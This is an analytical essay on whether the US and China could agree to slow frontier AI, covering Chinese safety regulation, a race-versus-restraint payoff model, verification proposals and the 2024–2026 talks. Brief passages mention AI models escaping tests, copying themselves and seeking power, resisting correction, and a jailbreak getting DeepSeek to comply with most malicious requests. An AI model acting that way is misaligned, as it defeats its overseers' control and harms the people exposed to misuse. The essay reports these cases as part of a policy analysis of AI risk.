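By late 2026, Party publications had acknowledged the danger on which the control argument depends, but it is less clear how seriously the top leaders take it. Sheehan told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit each new development into a story in which AGI is approaching, whereas China's leaders weigh new evidence without assuming that it is. If he is right, they may be slower to become alarmed than American safety researchers, but a serious accident could still change their minds.

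### What officials mean by safety and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI safety may mean censorship. Officials use the word for problems ranging from a model that escapes human control to a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen. For years, senior leaders said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

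In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* (which can mean "safety" or "security") that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers about safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed, pointing to standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 with help from 10 of the 17 companies. The standards require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions at least monthly. They list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions treats support for democratisation in Taiwan as one such violation.

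Colville is right that the pledge alone proves little, but he does not show that Chinese officials always mean censorship. The regulator's passage about an AI that copies itself and seeks power cannot refer to political content, nor can the *Qiushi* essay's warning about human survival.

"Loss of control" is ambiguous too. In guidelines for AI agents issued in May 2026, regulators listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software flaws. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. These are sensible precautions against an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends someone's money. They would also help against a more capable system that resisted correction, but only if it could not evade them.

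Chinese ideas about how AGI will arrive may add to the difference. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while American researchers are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. She attributes the contrast partly to China's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips. People who expect the slower route may think there will be time to notice and fix problems. However, the regulator's 2025 warning of a sudden leap shows that Chinese officials have at least considered the faster one.

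Officials also worry about losing control of society. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. Fear of unemployment has also grown. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that it has apparently reached high-level officials, who also worry about the public's growing anxiety. These fears could lead the Party to restrict how companies use AI while leaving them free to train ever more capable models.

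### What Beijing has done

Beijing gives up little by warning about the dangers of AI, and the warnings help its claim to a leading role in writing international rules. Limits on training would be better evidence of caution, because Chinese companies would lose ground by obeying them.

China regulates what companies release much more than what they train. A company must file a model with the internet regulator and meet its standards before launching it to the public. The standards require companies to filter training data, but the aim is to control the model's output. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. None of these measures caps the computing power a company may use or requires it to stop training when a model shows dangerous abilities. A wider law could change this, and Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior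 official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into one.

While Chinese models trail the best American ones, a careful government could reasonably decide that stopping them would do little to reduce the danger, so the lack of a training limit does not prove that Beijing is reckless. Beijing's caution will face a harder test if a Chinese company is about to build something more capable than any existing model.

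Chinese companies do little safety work of their own. By one count in 2025, only three of 13 leading labs published safety evaluations. Sheehan found in 2024 that most Chinese research on frontier safety came from universities. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that the companies see themselves as fast followers that can rely on American work on alignment and security. This plan would be risky if they caught up, because the most capable models might then have problems that nobody else had encountered.

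In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre is part of a government competing with China, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias. The result shows weak protection against misuse, but it is little evidence of whether a model would escape control. The Kimi K3 test is more relevant to that question, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test the month before.

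The Party already makes companies test their models on thousands of political questions, so it could also make them test for deception or self-copying and publish the results. Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies would lose customers under such restrictions, which would protect Chinese technology and limit misuse abroad but would not slow any training in China.

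Beijing's reaction to the American slowdown debate is the closest thing to a direct test. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". In the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

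Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that these attacks had little to do with slowing down. Amodei had also asked for tighter export controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American models. His company would benefit from both, so Chinese suspicion was understandable. Earlier that summer, Sam Altman of OpenAI and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had also said that safety might require a slower pace, without drawing an official Chinese rebuke. The lack of a rebuke doesn't show that Beijing agreed, and those statements attracted less attention, but the contrast supports Sheehan and Zhuang's reading.

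Chinese technologists and policy specialists reportedly responded with scepticism more than outright rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others thought a slowdown would not work. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one possible response. These members do not speak for Xi, and their interest has not become policy, but a Chinese slowdown is more open to debate in Beijing than race advocates assume.

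## Whether Beijing would make and keep a safety agreement

Even if Chinese leaders wanted to slow down, they would have to decide whether to trust the United States to do the same, and Washington would have the same doubt about Beijing. Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty rests mostly on this mutual doubt. He expects AI systems that do AI research to make years of progress in months. A country slightly ahead might then go from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones before its rival caught up, and might be able to disable the rival's army, perhaps even its nuclear forces. A government that had promised to hold back would be strongly tempted to attempt "breakout", leaving or secretly breaking the agreement to gain a decisive lead before others could respond.

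Aschenbrenner contrasted an agreement to hold back from superintelligence with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one side had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. If both had cut their arsenals to almost nothing, a small secret programme could have given the cheater overwhelming superiority. He thinks a superintelligence agreement would be unstable in the same way as those deeper cuts. He also doesn't expect fear to help much, because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what they stood to lose by coming second.

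His comparison fits best late in a race, when both sides are months from a decisive advantage. An agreement that stopped them much earlier would leave a cheat with more work to do and give the other side longer to notice. Aschenbrenner himself expected the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, and nobody could build a cluster that size in secret. But better algorithms could let a cheat manage with a much smaller one.

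### How danger and trust change the choice

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows what the disagreement depends on. Two countries each choose to restrain or to race. If both restrain, each gets 5. If either or both race, there is a probability *p* of catastrophe, in which case each gets −50. Without a catastrophe, a country that races alone gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0.

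| What happens | A country's expected payoff | If *p* = 0.05 | If *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p* | 7 | −2 |
| It restrains alone | −10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = −10 − 40*p* | −12 | −18 |
| Both race | −50*p* | −2.5 | −10 |

If its rival restrains, a country does better by racing when 10 − 60*p* is more than 5, which means when *p* is below 1/12, or about 8 percent. If its rival races, it does better by racing at any *p* below 1. So when *p* is below 1/12, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to restrain, with nothing to enforce it, gives neither country a reason to restrain.

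When *p* is above 1/12, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best by matching what the other does, so each wants to restrain if it is confident enough that the other will. If *p* is 0.2 and a country thinks its rival will restrain with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 5*q* − 18(1 − *q*) from restraint and −2*q* − 10(1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is better when *q* is above 8/15, or about 53 percent. The country would need to be 90 percent sure of its rival's restraint at *p* = 0.1, but only about 17 percent sure at *p* = 0.5.

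Each government would act on the danger it perceives, and the two may disagree. If Washington put *p* at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.05, Beijing would race even if it trusted the Americans completely. A larger prize would also make racing more attractive. If racing alone brought 100 instead of 10, as Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence might suggest, *p* would have to exceed 0.63 before a government did better by holding back when the other did.

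Verification lets each side check that the other is keeping an agreement, which makes trust easier and reduces the reward for cheating. Suppose a country that caught the other cheating would still have time to start racing and draw level. Then, even if there were no danger, a country with a better than even chance of being caught would expect a payoff of less than 5 from cheating and would do better to comply. So the case against a treaty depends heavily on how well the two countries could watch each other.

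### How the two sides could check

In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. They assumed the two countries would not trust each other. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, well below what companies already use for frontier models, and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check what they were used for. Governments could also use their own intelligence agencies, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspicious sites.

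Chips are a good thing to count because few companies can make advanced ones and large clusters use a great deal of electricity. But China has scattered many of its chips among small clusters, and some Chinese companies would have to admit that they obtained hardware in breach of American export controls. The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Research is harder to monitor than chips because a few researchers are much less conspicuous than a data centre. The MIRI researchers conceded that advances in AI could weaken their scheme, and that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

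China's record of keeping agreements is mixed. In September 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Intrusions fell for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Beijing did more to enforce the ban on CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. After scientists noticed that emissions were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China, it cracked down on illegal producers and emissions fell. Foreigners detected the cheating in both cases, but Beijing gave up little by closing some makers of foam chemicals, whereas stolen technology was valuable to it. An AGI programme would be more valuable still, so an agreement would probably need a credible threat to resume racing as well as a way to detect cheating.

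### Gaining a lead first or negotiating now

Many race advocates, Aschenbrenner among them, would rather negotiate after pulling ahead. Amodei's company, Anthropic, took a similar position in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from training on the output of American models and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which gives the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese companies catch up with American ones or even overtake them. Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best when the United States had a large advantage. It warned that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them.

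If the United States had a long lead and China had no hope of winning, Beijing would give up less by signing an agreement. But it would also have more reason to suspect that the agreement was meant to keep China behind permanently. In 2020 Beijing refused to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia on the ground that its own arsenal was far smaller. A large lead might also make Washington less willing to bargain, since it would be giving up more.

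The United States does not yet have the lead that Anthropic's plan requires. Fortune estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese model was about five months behind, so the gap would have to more than double. If it doesn't, the United States will have spent years antagonising the government whose cooperation it needs.

Max Tegmark rejected this approach in October 2024 in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a reply to Amodei's entente strategy. He argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the contest was a "suicide race" that everybody would lose, regardless of who finished first. In the terms of the game, he thinks *p* is so high that a country would gain nothing even by racing alone. He proposed that the American and Chinese governments each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, for their own protection, without waiting for a treaty.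 The standards would still allow useful AI that people could control. The two governments would then press other countries to follow. This plan requires very little trust only if both governments share his view of the danger, and neither has acted as though it does.

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, also argued for negotiating now. Talks can be worth having even before there is an agreement to sign. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

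The political commentator Richard Hanania raises a different objection, that American racing may provoke a Chinese effort to build AGI. Aschenbrenner answers that visible leaps in AI would prompt Beijing to act whatever Washington did. Anthropic similarly notes that China launched its major programmes to build its own chip industry years before the export controls. That is true, but it doesn't show that Beijing wanted AGI. Since Beijing has not yet made the all-out effort that Aschenbrenner forecast, American policy could still affect whether it does. Hanania's objection is weaker against quiet preparations, such as better security at American labs, than against a public crash programme.

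Anthropic's position is less one-sided than its May paper suggests. In June 2026 the company said it would expect to slow or pause its own development if others verifiably did so. A petition on pacing AI development followed in July. The June statement fits an assurance game, in which each player is willing to cooperate if the others do. It is in some tension with Amodei's statement in January that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. But one company cannot inspect a rival in Hangzhou or Beijing, so a promise of this kind depends on governments arranging the checks.

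### What the talks have produced

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on their technology sector. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second one. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither was known to want a machine making that decision.

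Official talks on AI then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first session had taken place that month, during the two countries' latest trade negotiations in the United States. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called those negotiations "very successful". Including AI in the trade talks gives it senior attention, but also means a tariff dispute could easily interrupt work on safety.

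Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American announcement called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

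Trump showed limited interest in going further. During the visit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

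As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Such a channel is useful only if each side knows what it must report. An AI company might also hesitate to tell its government about an accident if the news would go straight to a rival power.

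Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. Trump spoke of cooperating on "super intelligence" but told the wider gathering of leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

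Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese report of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and neither side had explained how one would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen wrote about it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would also limit only how armies use AI, so both countries could still train any AI they liked.

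Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't make clear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue separately. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who held back

Beijing was responsible for at least one clear failure, in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Race advocates can fairly cite this as evidence that China would drop a safety negotiation over an unrelated dispute. Amodei's second-hand report that Chinese officials showed little interest in AI safety also supports their view, though more weakly.

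Washington has been the more reluctant side since 2025. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China signed, and in the autumn of 2026 Trump resisted new guardrails and international rules while Xi asked for coordination. The Paris declaration was not binding, and Xi risked little by asking because he knew Trump would probably refuse. Still, people who say Beijing would never agree to limits on AI cannot cite a case in which it rejected limits that the United States had publicly offered.

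Other failures are not obviously either side's fault. Both delegations brought grievances to Geneva, and the change of administration and the trade war that followed would have made a second round difficult no matter which side wanted one. Both governments also agreed to the incident channel without publishing any rules for it. The United States imposed the November chip restrictions, but it had never promised to suspend them in return for safety talks.

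Neither government has publicly proposed a cap on training or inspections of the other's data centres, so Beijing has had no chance to accept or break such an agreement. Washington would learn more from making a limited offer than from another statement of principle. The two countries could, for instance, agree on which incidents each must report, or let technical staff from both sides test the same model for signs that it evades control. Beijing's answer and later conduct would help Washington judge how far it could trust a larger agreement.
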